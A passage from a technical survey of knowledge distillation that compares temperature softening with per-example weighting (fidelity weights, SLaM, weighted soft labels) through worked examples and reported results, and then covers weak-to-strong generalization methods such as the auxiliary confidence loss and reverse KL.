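The wrong-class part alone did about as well as standard distillation, while the true-class part made no difference for two students and harmed the others. Some of the harm comes from the temperature. For the WRN-16-2 student, the true-class part gave 73.24% at T = 1, almost the same as hard labels, so pure example weighting neither helped nor hurt this student. Its accuracy fell steadily as T rose. The hard-label loss was also kept at full strength, which makes the combined weights more even and this a weaker test of example weighting.

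Tang and colleagues' confidence-only target, by contrast, improved accuracy by 2.57 points on the same dataset. Their target also sets equal probabilities for the wrong classes. The true-class part doesn't constrain those probabilities, and its gradient on each wrong class is proportional to the student's current probability for that class. When the softened target lowers confidence in the true class, the most probable wrong class therefore rises the most. This suggests that a teacher's confidence helps mainly when another part of the target controls the wrong classes. One of Zhao and colleagues' ablations fits this explanation, since removing the true-class part while keeping a strong wrong-class part lowered the ResNet8×4 student's accuracy by about a point.

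The true-class part also became more useful as the training data got harder. Adding it to the wrong-class part raised accuracy by 1.51 and 0.85 points for two students when the training images were heavily altered. With 10%, 20% and 30% wrong labels, it changed accuracy by −0.03, +0.48 and +0.64 points, and on ImageNet it added 0.32. When a teacher is almost certain about every training image, its outputs carry little information about which ones are difficult. The ImageNet gain fits less well with Tang and colleagues' results, in which confidence added less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100.

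*Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* (2021) removed the distillation gradient on the true class's logit and kept the rest. The student was more accurate than with ordinary training but less accurate than with full distillation. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of class similarity, because the gradients on the wrong classes still contain the factor ω_y.

### Removing the second weight

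Zhao and colleagues replace 1 − p_y with a constant β, so the wrong-class part has the same weight on every example. For the ResNet8×4 student, β = 1 raised accuracy from 73.63% to 74.79%, and β = 8 raised it to 76.32%. Across 11 teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-100, their method beat standard distillation by 1.0 to 3.0 points.

Some of this gain may come from stronger distillation overall, because β = 8 multiplies most of the soft term without changing the hard-label loss. The paper also set β separately for each teacher, from 2 to 8, with larger values for teachers whose true-class logit was further above the next-highest logit. It gives only weak evidence for its argument that confident examples carry the best information. A student scored 74.23% when it used the wrong-class part only on the half of the images where the teacher was most confident, and 73.96% when it used that part only on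 the other half.

Raising the temperature has part of the same effect as decoupling, because it increases the weight on the wrong-class part. At T = 4, the running example's softened probability for cat is 0.442, so that weight is 0.558 instead of 0.138. Anyone comparing decoupled with standard distillation should therefore tune T for both.

Zheng and Cheng (2025), in *Rethinking Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, reran the comparison with teachers trained on heavily altered images. Decoupling still scored higher on all 11 pairs, but by 0.35 to 1.96 points, a smaller margin than before on every pair. On Cityscapes, where the model labels each pixel of a street scene, decoupling scored slightly below standard distillation for one student (76.99 against 77.03) and clearly below for the other (74.67 against 75.46). Their own version separates the teacher's five most probable classes, rather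 than the true class, from the rest, and gained another 0.2 to 1.1 points on CIFAR-100.

Other researchers disagree about how many wrong classes a student should learn from. Tang and colleagues kept only the largest probabilities and spread the remainder evenly. Keeping 25 classes raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 75.94% to 76.17%, and keeping 500 raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.49% to 77.85%. In *DeepKD*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2025) also treat improbable classes as noise, but include more of them as training proceeds. *Triage knowledge distillation for speaker verification* (2026) separates a small set of easily confused classes from the rest and shrinks that set during training. Frank and Davis, however, found useful information in very small probabilities, and their students did worse on label-smoothed targets matched to each image's entropy. That result also suggests that giving each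 example the right amount of softness isn't enough.

### Running the controls on your own teacher

The controls are worth running if p_y(T) varies widely across training examples, which you can check before training any students by saving the teacher's softened output for each example. If p_y(T) is nearly constant, the teacher's confidence can't distinguish examples, and any benefit must come from softening in general or from the probabilities on the wrong classes.

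It is best to build the artificial targets after applying the temperature. For the running example at T = 4, they would be:

| Target | Cat | Lynx | Dog | Truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full teacher output | 0.442 | 0.268 | 0.163 | 0.127 |
| True-class confidence only | 0.442 | 0.186 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| One permutation of the wrong classes | 0.442 | 0.127 | 0.268 | 0.163 |

Spreading the remaining probability evenly at T = 1 and softening afterwards would give cat a probability of 0.409, which changes the confidence that the control is supposed to preserve. The control should use the true class rather than the teacher's top class wherever labels exist, and every student should have the same T, λ and factor T².

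1. Train one student on hard labels and another on a uniform target that gives the true class the average of p_y(T) over the dataset. The difference between them is the effect of softening every example equally.

2. Train a student on the confidence-only targets. Its lead over the uniformly softened student is what the teacher's confidence on individual examples adds.

3. Shuffle those confidence-only targets among examples of the same class and train again. If accuracy doesn't fall, the student benefits from varied softness but not from knowing which examples are doubtful.

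4. Train a student on the full outputs. Its lead over the confidence-only student measures the value of the wrong-class probabilities.

5. Shuffle the full outputs among examples of the same class, as *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) does in experiments with small networks. Each class keeps its average similarities, so a drop in accuracy means that the information about individual examples was useful.

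6. Train on hard labels with p_y as a weight, rescaled to average 1, and then with the same weights shuffled. Without the rescaling, the weights would also lower the effective learning rate.

The last pair shows whether weights can replace soft targets. For language models, *Distill What You Trust* (2026) describes a gentler version for token weights, which replaces each token's weight with the average for its response. This keeps the total weight the same but removes the variation within each response.

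Every comparison needs several seeds. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) first ran 24 combinations of teacher, temperature and hard-label weight with a single seed, then repeated six of them with two more seeds because one pattern in the results looked like an accident of the first. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.19 points. Five runs of each control are then enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 points, roughly the size of many effects in these papers.

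## Choosing between softening every target and down-weighting some examples

Softening changes an example's target, while weighting changes how much the example counts. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, treat the teacher's output as prior knowledge about each input. In the loss they derive, this output counts as a number of extra labels, divided among the classes in proportion to the teacher's probabilities. If the soft term has a weight of 0.9 and the true label 0.1, the output counts as nine extra labels. A temperature or a uniform floor changes how those labels are divided, and a weight on the soft term changes how many there are.

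When the teacher in the running example mistakes a lynx for a cat, its nine extra labels outweigh the true one. With only one extra label, lynx would lead cat by 0.558 to 0.431. No temperature or floor changes the teacher's top class, so it is still cat after softening. Fang and colleagues argue that the number of extra labels should vary from input to input because the teacher is more reliable on some inputs than on others.

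On unlabelled data, a weight can help only by letting other examples count for more.

### A confident error among hesitant right answers

Suppose a small student in a two-class problem can't tell three unlabelled inputs apart, so it has to give them all the same output. All three belong to the same class, and the teacher gives that class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01. Cross-entropy is lowest when the student outputs the average target, 0.403. That is below 0.5, so the student gets all three wrong, although the teacher got two right.

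At T = 4 the targets become 0.525, 0.525 and 0.241, and their average is 0.430, still below one half. The student's logits grow by a factor of 4 when it returns to temperature 1, so the deployed student gives the correct class a probability of only 0.246, and softening has made it more confident in the wrong answer. A uniform floor or a confidence penalty moves the average towards 0.5 but never past it.

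Giving the third input a weight w changes the average to (1.2 + 0.01w) / (2 + w), which exceeds 0.5 when w is below about 0.41. Replacing the teacher's outputs with hard labels also works, since the teacher's top class is right for two of the three inputs. Even sharpening the targets, with T below about 0.37, would correct the student.

The weight works because it singles out the third input. Softening only that input's target, using a floor with ε above 0.59, also lifts the average past one half. A developer therefore has several remedies if they can identify the bad example, but otherwise has to treat every example alike.

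The result also depends on the student being unable to tell the three inputs apart. If it could, it would fit each one separately and copy the teacher's error on the third at any weight above zero.

### A confident right answer among weaker errors

Now suppose the logits for the correct class, measured against the other class, are −2, −2 and 4.5. The teacher is wrong twice and right once, and it is most confident when it is right. At T = 1 the average target is 0.409, so the student fails. At T = 4 the average is 0.503 and the student just succeeds. These are the probabilities the student gives the correct class in the two cases:

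| Training target | Logits 0.4, 0.4, −4.6 | Logits −2, −2, 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's hard labels | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| T = 1 | 0.403 | 0.409 |
| T = 4, during training | 0.430 | 0.503 |
| T = 4, when deployed | 0.246 | 0.513 |
| Very high T, when deployed | 0.221 | 0.542 |

With hard labels the student learns the majority vote, at T = 1 it learns the average probability, and at very high temperatures it learns the average logit. The average logit is −1.26 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. A high temperature therefore gives the most influence to the teacher's most extreme predictions, which is good if those predictions are usually right.

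Weights can also fix the second case, if the two wrong inputs each get a weight below about 0.64. But the obvious weight, the teacher's confidence, fixes neither case. In the second, it raises the student's probability only from 0.409 to 0.432. In the first, it gives the confident error a weight of 0.99 and the right answers 0.6 each, which lowers the student's probability from 0.403 to 0.333. How much weighting helps therefore depends on how well the weights pick out errors.

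### Fidelity-weighted learning

Dehghani, Mehrjou and colleagues (2017), in *Fidelity-Weighted Learning*, worked with many cheap, unreliable labels and a few good ones. They first trained the student on the cheap labels, which came from a keyword-matching formula for ranking documents and from a word list for judging the sentiment of sentences. They then trained the teacher on the good labels, using the student's internal representation of each input. The teacher was a Gaussian process, a model whose predictions come with an uncertainty Σ that grows with distance from its training examples. Finally the teacher relabelled all the data, and the student trained on the new labels with its learning rate for each example multiplied by

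exp(−β · Σ)

When the teacher is very uncertain about an example, the student's parameters barely change, so the student keeps what it learned from the cheap labels. Setting β to 0 removes the weighting. Of the five values tested, β = 1 worked best on both real tasks.

The weights improved results on all four benchmarks. Mean average precision, a measure of ranking quality, rose from 0.298 to 0.312 on one document collection and from 0.139 to 0.147 on the other. On two sets of sentiment data, the F1 score rose from 0.720 to 0.747 and from 0.659 to 0.683. Some of the gain may come from smaller training steps, since the multiplier never exceeds 1. The paper tested a constant multiplier, but on the cheap labels rather than the teacher's.

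This signal is useful because it comes from a Gaussian process, which is designed to be uncertain about inputs unlike its training data, whereas a neural network classifier can be 99% confident about them.

### Weights that correct the expected loss

Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples*, derive a weight from the error itself. Let p be the probability that the teacher's label is wrong on an input. Let d be the distortion, meaning the student's loss on the teacher's wrong label divided by its loss on the true one. The weight is

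w = 1 / (1 + p · (d − 1))

Suppose the teacher is wrong 30% of the time on inputs like this one, and the student gives 0.7 to the correct class and 0.2 to the class the teacher would wrongly choose. The student's loss is 0.357 on the true label and 1.609 on the wrong one, so their ratio, d, is 4.51. Its average loss on the teacher's labels is 0.73, about twice what it would be if the labels were all correct. The formula gives w = 0.487, which brings the average back to 0.357.

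Neither p nor d is known for an unlabelled input. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate both from a small labelled validation set. They find the examples on which the teacher's and student's confidences were closest to those on the input, and average the results on those examples. They also cap w at 1, because when the teacher and student give the same wrong answer, d is below 1 and the uncapped formula would increase the weight on a mistake.

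The teachers were trained on part of each image dataset and then labeled most of the rest. Weights calculated once, before the main training run, raised accuracy over unweighted distillation at T = 1 by 0.4 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, 0.1 to 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and about 0.2 on ImageNet. Recalculating the weights after every pass helped on most datasets but not much on CIFAR-100.

Iliopoulos and colleagues also compared their method with fidelity weights based on the entropy of the teacher's output. Unlike the entropy weights, theirs also depend on the student's confidence. On CIFAR-10, with weights recalculated after every pass, their method was 1.0 to 1.5 points better, and multiplying the two weights added another 0.6 to 1.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the methods were within 0.3 points of each other in four of five comparisons.

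The correction makes the average loss right for the current student, but in practice the weights stay fixed while the student trains. With a fixed weight, the best output for an input considered alone is still the teacher's average label, including its errors.

### Student-label mixing

Kontonis, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *SLaM*, get around this by changing the student's output inside the loss instead of weighting the example. (The name stands for student-label mixing.) Let α be the probability that the teacher's top class is correct. With two classes, the loss compares the teacher's label with

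α · q + (1 − α) · (1 − q)

where q is the student's probability for a class. If the teacher is right 70% of the time and the student is certain of the true class, the mixture gives that class 0.7, which is exactly how often the teacher chooses it. The loss is therefore lowest when the student is right and certain. A student trained directly on the same labels would do best at 0.7.

The mixture also limits the damage from wrong labels. If a student gives the true class a probability of 0.99, a wrong label would normally produce a loss of 4.61. With α = 0.7, the loss is 1.19.

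With more classes, Kontonis and colleagues assume that when the teacher's top class is wrong, the true one is among its k most probable classes, so they spread the error over only those k. This is more realistic than a uniform floor. An ImageNet teacher trained on 10% of the labels was right 53% of the time, but the true class was among its top ten 84% of the time. Forward correction, described earlier for noisy labels, uses the same idea with one noise rate for every example. SLaM instead estimates α for each example from the teacher's margin, the gap between its top two probabilities, by fitting an increasing step function to a validation set, usually of 500 examples.

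These are some of the accuracies on unlabelled data, at T = 1:

| Dataset and share with true labels | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | Example weights (2022) | SLaM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 36.0% | 37.9% | 38.6% | 42.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 35% | 62.1% | 63.5% | 63.6% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet, 5% | 39.5% | 41.7% | 41.7% | 48.1% |
| ImageNet, 15% | 59.6% | 62.3% | 62.3% | 64.1% |
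| ImageNet, 30% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 69.1% |

SLaM's advantage is large with a poor teacher and disappears with a good one. This follows from the method because the mixture is just the student's ordinary output when α = 1. The scores are each run's best test accuracy during training, which somewhat inflates the results for every method.

Kontonis and colleagues also compared SLaM with uncertainty weights on CIFAR-100. They measured uncertainty by how much the teacher's output varied over ten random crops of each image, and tried weighting strengths from mild to nearly complete removal of the uncertain images. SLaM alone usually did much better than the weights alone. Adding SLaM to the weights improved accuracy at every strength and made the choice of strength matter less.

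A simpler baseline, a truncated form of cross-entropy, deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It caps the loss from any single label and needs no estimate of the teacher's reliability. It beat the 2022 weights in 13 of 18 comparisons on the three smaller image datasets. On CelebA, where the task was to classify faces as male or female, it also beat SLaM when true labels were scarcest (90.8% against 90.4%).

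SLaM assumes that every input has one right answer. If a blurred photograph has a 0.7 probability of showing a cat, a calibrated teacher's target of 0.7 is correct, but SLaM would still push the student to probability 1. This is a serious drawback when the student's probabilities matter.

### Weighted soft labels

When the training data have true labels, a weighting scheme can use them to find the teacher's errors. *Rethinking Soft Labels for Knowledge Distillation* starts with examples where the soft target works against the label. It splits the distillation loss into the hard-label loss and a remainder, then compares their gradients on the true class's logit. It calls an example a "regularization sample" if the remainder's gradient is larger. At T = 1, this happens exactly when the student is more confident in the true class than the teacher.

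Such examples were common. At T = 4 on CIFAR-100, they made up 17,709 of the 50,000 training images with an ordinary teacher and 24,775 with a smoothed one, whose student was also slightly worse. Removing the soft term on these examples might seem the natural response, but it lowered accuracy:

| Where the student used soft targets | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 73.26% |
| Only on regularization samples | 73.86% |
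| Everywhere except on them | 74.59% |
| Everywhere | 74.92% |

All four students trained on the true label of every image, so the 0.33-point drop came from discarding the teacher's predictions, not from discarding images. A target that lowers the student's confidence can still contain useful information about the other classes.

The paper therefore gives these examples less weight instead of none. With q_y and p_y as the student's and teacher's probabilities for the true class at T = 1, the soft term's weight is

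1 − exp(−log q_y / log p_y)

For the half-trained student in the running example, the weight is 0.985 if the photograph shows a cat. If it shows a lynx, the weight is 0.53, because the teacher gives lynx only 0.117. Once the student gives lynx 0.9, the weight drops to 0.05, so the teacher has little effect on an answer the student has learned from the label.

For this pair, the weights raised accuracy from 74.92% to 75.78%. Across eight CIFAR-100 pairs, they improved on standard distillation by 0.9 to 2.7 points, although the standard distillation scores came from an earlier benchmark. On ImageNet, the gains were 1.0 and 1.4 points. With smoothed teachers, the weights added about a point and roughly halved the disadvantage of smoothing.

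One ablation casts doubt on the explanation. When the regularization samples were excluded from the soft term, the weights still added 0.76 points, compared with 0.86 on the full dataset, so most of the benefit may have little to do with those samples. The method also multiplies the whole soft term by 2.25, a value chosen by grid search, and stronger distillation overall could account for part of the gain.

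*JetCoRD* (2026), a method for classifying sprays of particles from collisions, uses the label more bluntly, setting the soft term's weight to zero wherever the teacher's top class is wrong. Elsewhere the weight is σ(5m), where σ is the logistic function and m is the gap between the teacher's top two logits. Because m can't be negative, this weight is always at least 0.5 when the teacher is correct, although the paper describes it as also approaching zero when the top two logits are close. At a gap of 2 it is already above 0.999, so in practice the rule does little more than drop the soft term where the teacher is wrong. It would solve both of the three-input cases, but only by using labels that would make the teacher's vote unnecessary there.

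### Temperature and weights head to head

The most direct comparison is an experiment by Iliopoulos and colleagues on CIFAR-100, with a teacher that was 56% accurate. They trained students at eight temperatures, with and without their weights. These are five of the eight:

| T | Unweighted | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 57.6% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 57.2% | 57.1% |
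| 5 | 56.9% | 57.0% |

Compared with the unweighted student at T = 1, the best temperature alone added 0.37 points, the weights alone added 0.39, and the two together added 0.63. At T = 3 and above, the weights made no clear difference. The standard deviations over three runs were 0.1 to 0.25 points, so neither method is clearly better than the other.

SLaM also beat ordinary distillation at every dataset size when each method used its own best pair of temperatures. Kontonis and colleagues allowed one temperature for images the teacher had trained on and another for new images, because the teacher was much more confident on the first group.

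In the temperature experiments of Luong and colleagues, using true labels for the most confident targets mostly worked better than softening those targets further, but per-example temperatures improved results more than example weights did. Their example weights are largest where teacher and student both have large logits, whereas the 2021 weights shrink as the student becomes confident in the right answer. Aizawa and Hayashi report that their per-example temperatures generally helped both the weighted and unweighted forms of transformed teacher matching, which also suggests that softening and weighting are compatible.

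Park, Yeom and Lee (2026), in *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers*, measured something that no temperature can change, the order in which a teacher ranks the classes. They distilled a large and a small ResNet-34 into the same student, using only 10% of CIFAR-100. The small teacher was 12 points less accurate, but its student scored 62.5%, against 46.9% for the large teacher's. They then built hybrid targets that took the class order from one teacher and the sorted logits from the other:

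| Class order from | Sorted logits from | Student, 10% of the data | Student, 90% of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large teacher | Large teacher | 46.9% | 78.8% |
| Large teacher | Small teacher | 55.1% | 78.6% |
| Small teacher | Large teacher | 50.8% | 79.0% |
| Small teacher | Small teacher | 62.5% | 75.3% |

Changing the sizes of the logits recovered about half of the gap. A temperature would be a cruder way to do this, since it scales all the differences between logits by the same factor. Recovering the remaining 7.4 points also required the small teacher's class order. Neither temperature nor weighting can change that order, so in this case another teacher was the better remedy.

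### What weighting costs

Weighting examples by confidence removes hard examples along with wrong ones. Park and colleagues ranked training images by the probability a small teacher gave the true class, then trained students on the easiest, middle or hardest part. The hard images were the most useful when they kept most of the data, but the best choice shifted towards easy ones as they kept less. A developer with plenty of data therefore loses the most by discarding low-confidence examples. However, this ranking used true labels. On unlabelled data, low confidence also makes it more likely that the teacher's target is wrong, which is a reason to discard an example even though it may be a useful hard one.

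Weighting also changes the mix of classes. Suppose there are 1,000 cats and 1,000 lynxes, and the teacher is confident on 90% of the cats and half of the lynxes. Keeping only the confident examples leaves 900 cats and 500 lynxes, so the student learns that cats are 1.8 times as common, which adds about 0.59 to its logit for cat on every image. Rescaling the weights so that each class keeps its original total avoids this. Park and colleagues select the same share of every class for the same reason.

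Down-weighting some examples can also change the mix within a class. When Dehghani and colleagues used their confidence scores to decide how often to sample each example, the student trained mostly on inputs close to the few with good labels. It improved quickly at first, then slowed, and needed many more passes to approach the version trained on every example with adjusted learning rates. Park and colleagues similarly found that, when data were scarce, the choice among images of suitable difficulty mattered. Choosing those with the most varied teacher outputs gained up to 1.2 points over random selection, while choosing those with the most similar outputs lost up to 2.1.

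The most serious problem with down-weighting arises when the teacher is confidently wrong. In the first three-input case, entropy-based fidelity weights would give each of the two right answers a weight of 0.24 and the error a weight of 0.89, and the student's probability for the correct class would fall to 0.215. *I-SDPO* (2026), which applies entropy weights when a language model learns from its own outputs, notes that the weights reduce exposure to uncertain targets but cannot correct "a confidently biased teacher".

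SLaM has the same weakness. If validation data show the teacher is right 60% of the time at the first two margins and 95% at the third, SLaM would give the correct class in that case a probability below 4%. That would be reasonable on those figures, because one answer that is right 95% of the time outweighs two that are right 60% of the time. The method fails when confident errors are more common among the student's inputs than in the validation set. Also, its step function can only rise with the margin, so it can't represent a teacher that becomes less accurate at the highest margins.

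Other signals can catch some of these errors. *Knowledge Distillation with Adapted Weight* (2025) weights examples by influence, an estimate of how training on an example affects the model's performance on other data. When 10% or 20% of the training examples were deliberately given wrong labels, most of the mislabelled ones received weights below 1. But these were random errors in the dataset's labels, which are easier to spot than a teacher's systematic mistakes because they conflict with the labels of similar examples.

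### Deciding whether the weights can work

A few hundred labelled examples that the teacher hasn't seen are enough for a first check. The developer can sort them by the proposed signal and count the teacher's errors at each level. For example, the teacher might make 200 errors on 1,000 examples, with 150 of them among the 300 examples with the lowest confidence. Dropping those 300 would cut the error rate of the remaining targets from 20% to 7%, but it would also discard 150 correct targets. If only 90 of the errors were among those 300, the error rate would fall only to 16%, and 210 correct targets would be discarded. In that case, weighting by confidence would help little, and the developer would need a better signal, such as true labels or a separate model trained to predict the teacher's errors.

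It also helps to check for errors among the most confident examples, at the top of the ranking. If there are almost none, a higher temperature is safe to try, since it gives those examples more influence. If a noticeable share are wrong, softening may strengthen the errors, as in the first three-input case.

When the check is promising, it makes sense to tune the temperature with equal weights first, because it is a single setting and tuning it can help as much as weighting. The next step is to add weights, rescaled to average 1 as in *I-SDPO*, at that temperature and at the next lower one. Mild weights, such as 0.5 for the least reliable fifth of the examples, are worth trying before removing any examples. On labelled data, applying the weights only to the soft term lets the student keep learning from the true label where the teacher is uncertain.

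## When the teacher is weaker than the student

A student that perfectly copies a weaker teacher performs no better than the teacher. To do better, it has to depart from the teacher's labels, mostly where they are wrong. Softening and weighting are therefore used for a different purpose here, to limit how much of the teacher's error the student learns.

### A model of people supervising more capable AI

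Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgements of their answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a future superhuman system writes a million lines of complicated code, its supervisors may be unable to judge whether the code is safe to run. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman system.

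They fine-tune the small pretrained model on true labels and then use its outputs on new examples to fine-tune the large one. They also fine-tune a second copy of the large model on true labels, and its score serves as the ceiling. The result is expressed as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

PGR is 0 if the student is no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with true labels. For example, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to teach a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to judge proposed answers to science questions. The teacher was 64.7% accurate, the student 77.9%, and the same Qwen model trained on true labels 93.4%, so the PGR was 13.2 / 28.7, or 0.46.

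Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Nearly all the students beat their teachers. On 22 language datasets, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest teachers but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were close in size. In predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, students recovered only about 10%.

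Their explanation is that the large model learned much of what the task requires during pretraining, so the labels only need to show it which task to do, and even flawed labels can do that.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways that probably make the results look too good. A superhuman model may have learned a lot about how people think, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors. The pretraining data also contain human-level answers to tasks like these, but nobody will have written superhuman answers for a future model to train on.

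PGR can also be misleading because the large model may be able to do the task without any teaching. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used OLMo2-1B, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, to teach OLMo2-13B on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The teacher scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on the teacher's labels, and 81.2% after training on true labels. The student's PGR is 83%, although the teacher's labels added only 0.9 of the 7.4 points that true labels added. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure recovery starting from the untrained student's score, which gives 12%.

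### How much of the error students copy

With unlimited data and training, a student that can represent its teacher's outputs would reproduce every error, and PGR would be zero. Real students train briefly on limited data, but Burns and colleagues still found clear signs of copying. In many cases, students agreed with their teachers noticeably more often than the teachers were right.

When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. It hadn't seen any example twice, so it was learning the pattern of the teacher's mistakes, not memorising individual labels. Stopping when accuracy on true labels peaked would have added about 5 points of PGR on the preference task and 15 on the language tasks. A real supervisor wouldn't have those labels, and using the teacher's labels to decide when to stop captured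 only about a third of the gain on the language tasks.

Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model has difficulty fitting a smaller model's errors, at least with limited data. In their initial experiments with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. A weak teacher's errors therefore do more harm when the student can easily learn the rule behind them.

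### Rewarding confidence

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, including those that contradict the teacher. Let p be the teacher's soft label, q the student's output, and q̂ the student's output rounded to a hard label. The auxiliary confidence loss is

L = (1 − α) · H(p, q) + α · H(q̂, q)

This is the same as training on the mixed target (1 − α) · p + α · q̂. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.6. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α = 0.5, the target becomes 0.65, so the student keeps its answer and grows slightly more confident. But if the student starts at 0.4, the target is 0.15, and the loss strengthens its mistake.

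If the rounding threshold is one half and α = 0.5, the target never crosses one half from the student's current answer, however sure the teacher is. The student must therefore learn the task reasonably well before the extra term reaches full strength. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, note that the method's warm-up phase needs careful tuning.

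The confidence loss encourages confident predictions, whereas a confidence penalty discourages them. EleutherAI, an open research group, also tested a version without the rounding, which adds α · H(q) to the loss. This is the confidence penalty's entropy term with its sign reversed. A student that confidently disagrees with a much better teacher is usually wrong, but it may well be right when the teacher is weaker.

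With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. It reduced the student's agreement with the teacher mainly on examples where the teacher was wrong. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain training.

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss on open models, with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 teaching the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.135 on a one-sided t-test, and 0.079 on a rank test). If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would happen only 1.3% of the time. The higher p-values imply that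 the drops on the other five datasets were mostly larger than the typical gain.

This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because EleutherAI estimates that its two models fall in a size range where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect. But the evidence for the largest gain still comes only from one family of proprietary models.

EleutherAI set the rounding threshold to the median of the student's last 32 predictions, so that about half the rounded labels were positive. This stops the student from drifting towards the same answer for every example. It suits these datasets, which have roughly equal numbers of examples in each class, but it would create errors on a task where one class is rare.

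Lang and colleagues compared the confidence loss with several alternatives, including reverse KL and their own selective method, which are both explained below. The student is always the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Teacher and dataset | Teacher | Plain training | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective | True labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 78.5% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
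| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 66.3% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the confidence loss made GPT-2's student less accurate than GPT-2. The student trained without that loss was only 65.9% accurate, so the loss had many wrong answers to reinforce. With the better teacher, the same loss helped.

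### Reverse KL divergence

Standard distillation minimises KL(p ‖ q), often called the forward KL. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, swap the two distributions and minimise KL(q ‖ p), the reverse KL. Suppose the teacher gives its preferred answer, out of two, a probability of 0.6:

| Student's probability for that answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
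| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 2.09 | 0.86 |

As the student approaches certainty in either answer, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL approaches −log of the probability that the teacher gives to the student's answer. With a teacher that is 60% sure, that limit is 0.51 if the student agrees and 0.92 if it disagrees. If the teacher were 99% sure, the limit for disagreeing would be 4.61. Reverse KL therefore penalizes a student much less for contradicting an unsure teacher than for contradicting a confident one.

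Yao and colleagues argue that forward KL forces the student to cover every class the teacher gives some probability. That is useful when those probabilities show which classes are similar, but a weak teacher's probabilities on the wrong classes may be mostly noise. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the teacher's main answer. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because every task has two classes and so only one wrong class.

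They also prove a guarantee. Let p* be the true class probabilities, and average every term over inputs. Then, under certain assumptions, the student that minimises the reverse KL satisfies

KL(p* ‖ q) ≤ KL(p* ‖ p) − KL(q ‖ p)

The student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. The proof assumes that only the last layer is trained, that some setting of this layer gives exactly the true probabilities, and that the available students form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also available. Xu and colleagues point out that softmax classifiers generally break the convexity assumption. Their version drops this assumption but adds an error term, which they can prove vanishes in a simple regression model but not more generally.

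In the experiments, GPT-2 models taught larger models to predict which of two responses is less harmful or more helpful, using 4,000 weak labels. Averaged over three runs, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 settings. It also beat plain training in all six of Lang and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. These gains are smaller than the best ones from the confidence loss, but more consistent.

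The evidence for reverse cross-entropy, H(q, p), is weaker. This loss equals reverse KL plus the student's entropy, so it also rewards confidence, and on a single example its minimum puts all the probability on the teacher's top class. Yao and colleagues found that it matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings. In a similar comparison by Xu and colleagues, which included larger Qwen models, it beat ordinary cross-entropy in 7 of 12. The confidence loss did so in the same seven. These included all six settings on helpfulness, where accuracy was below 70%, but only one on harmlessness, where it was above 90%. This suggests that both losses help because they push the student towards confidence, and that this push helps more when the labels are less certain.

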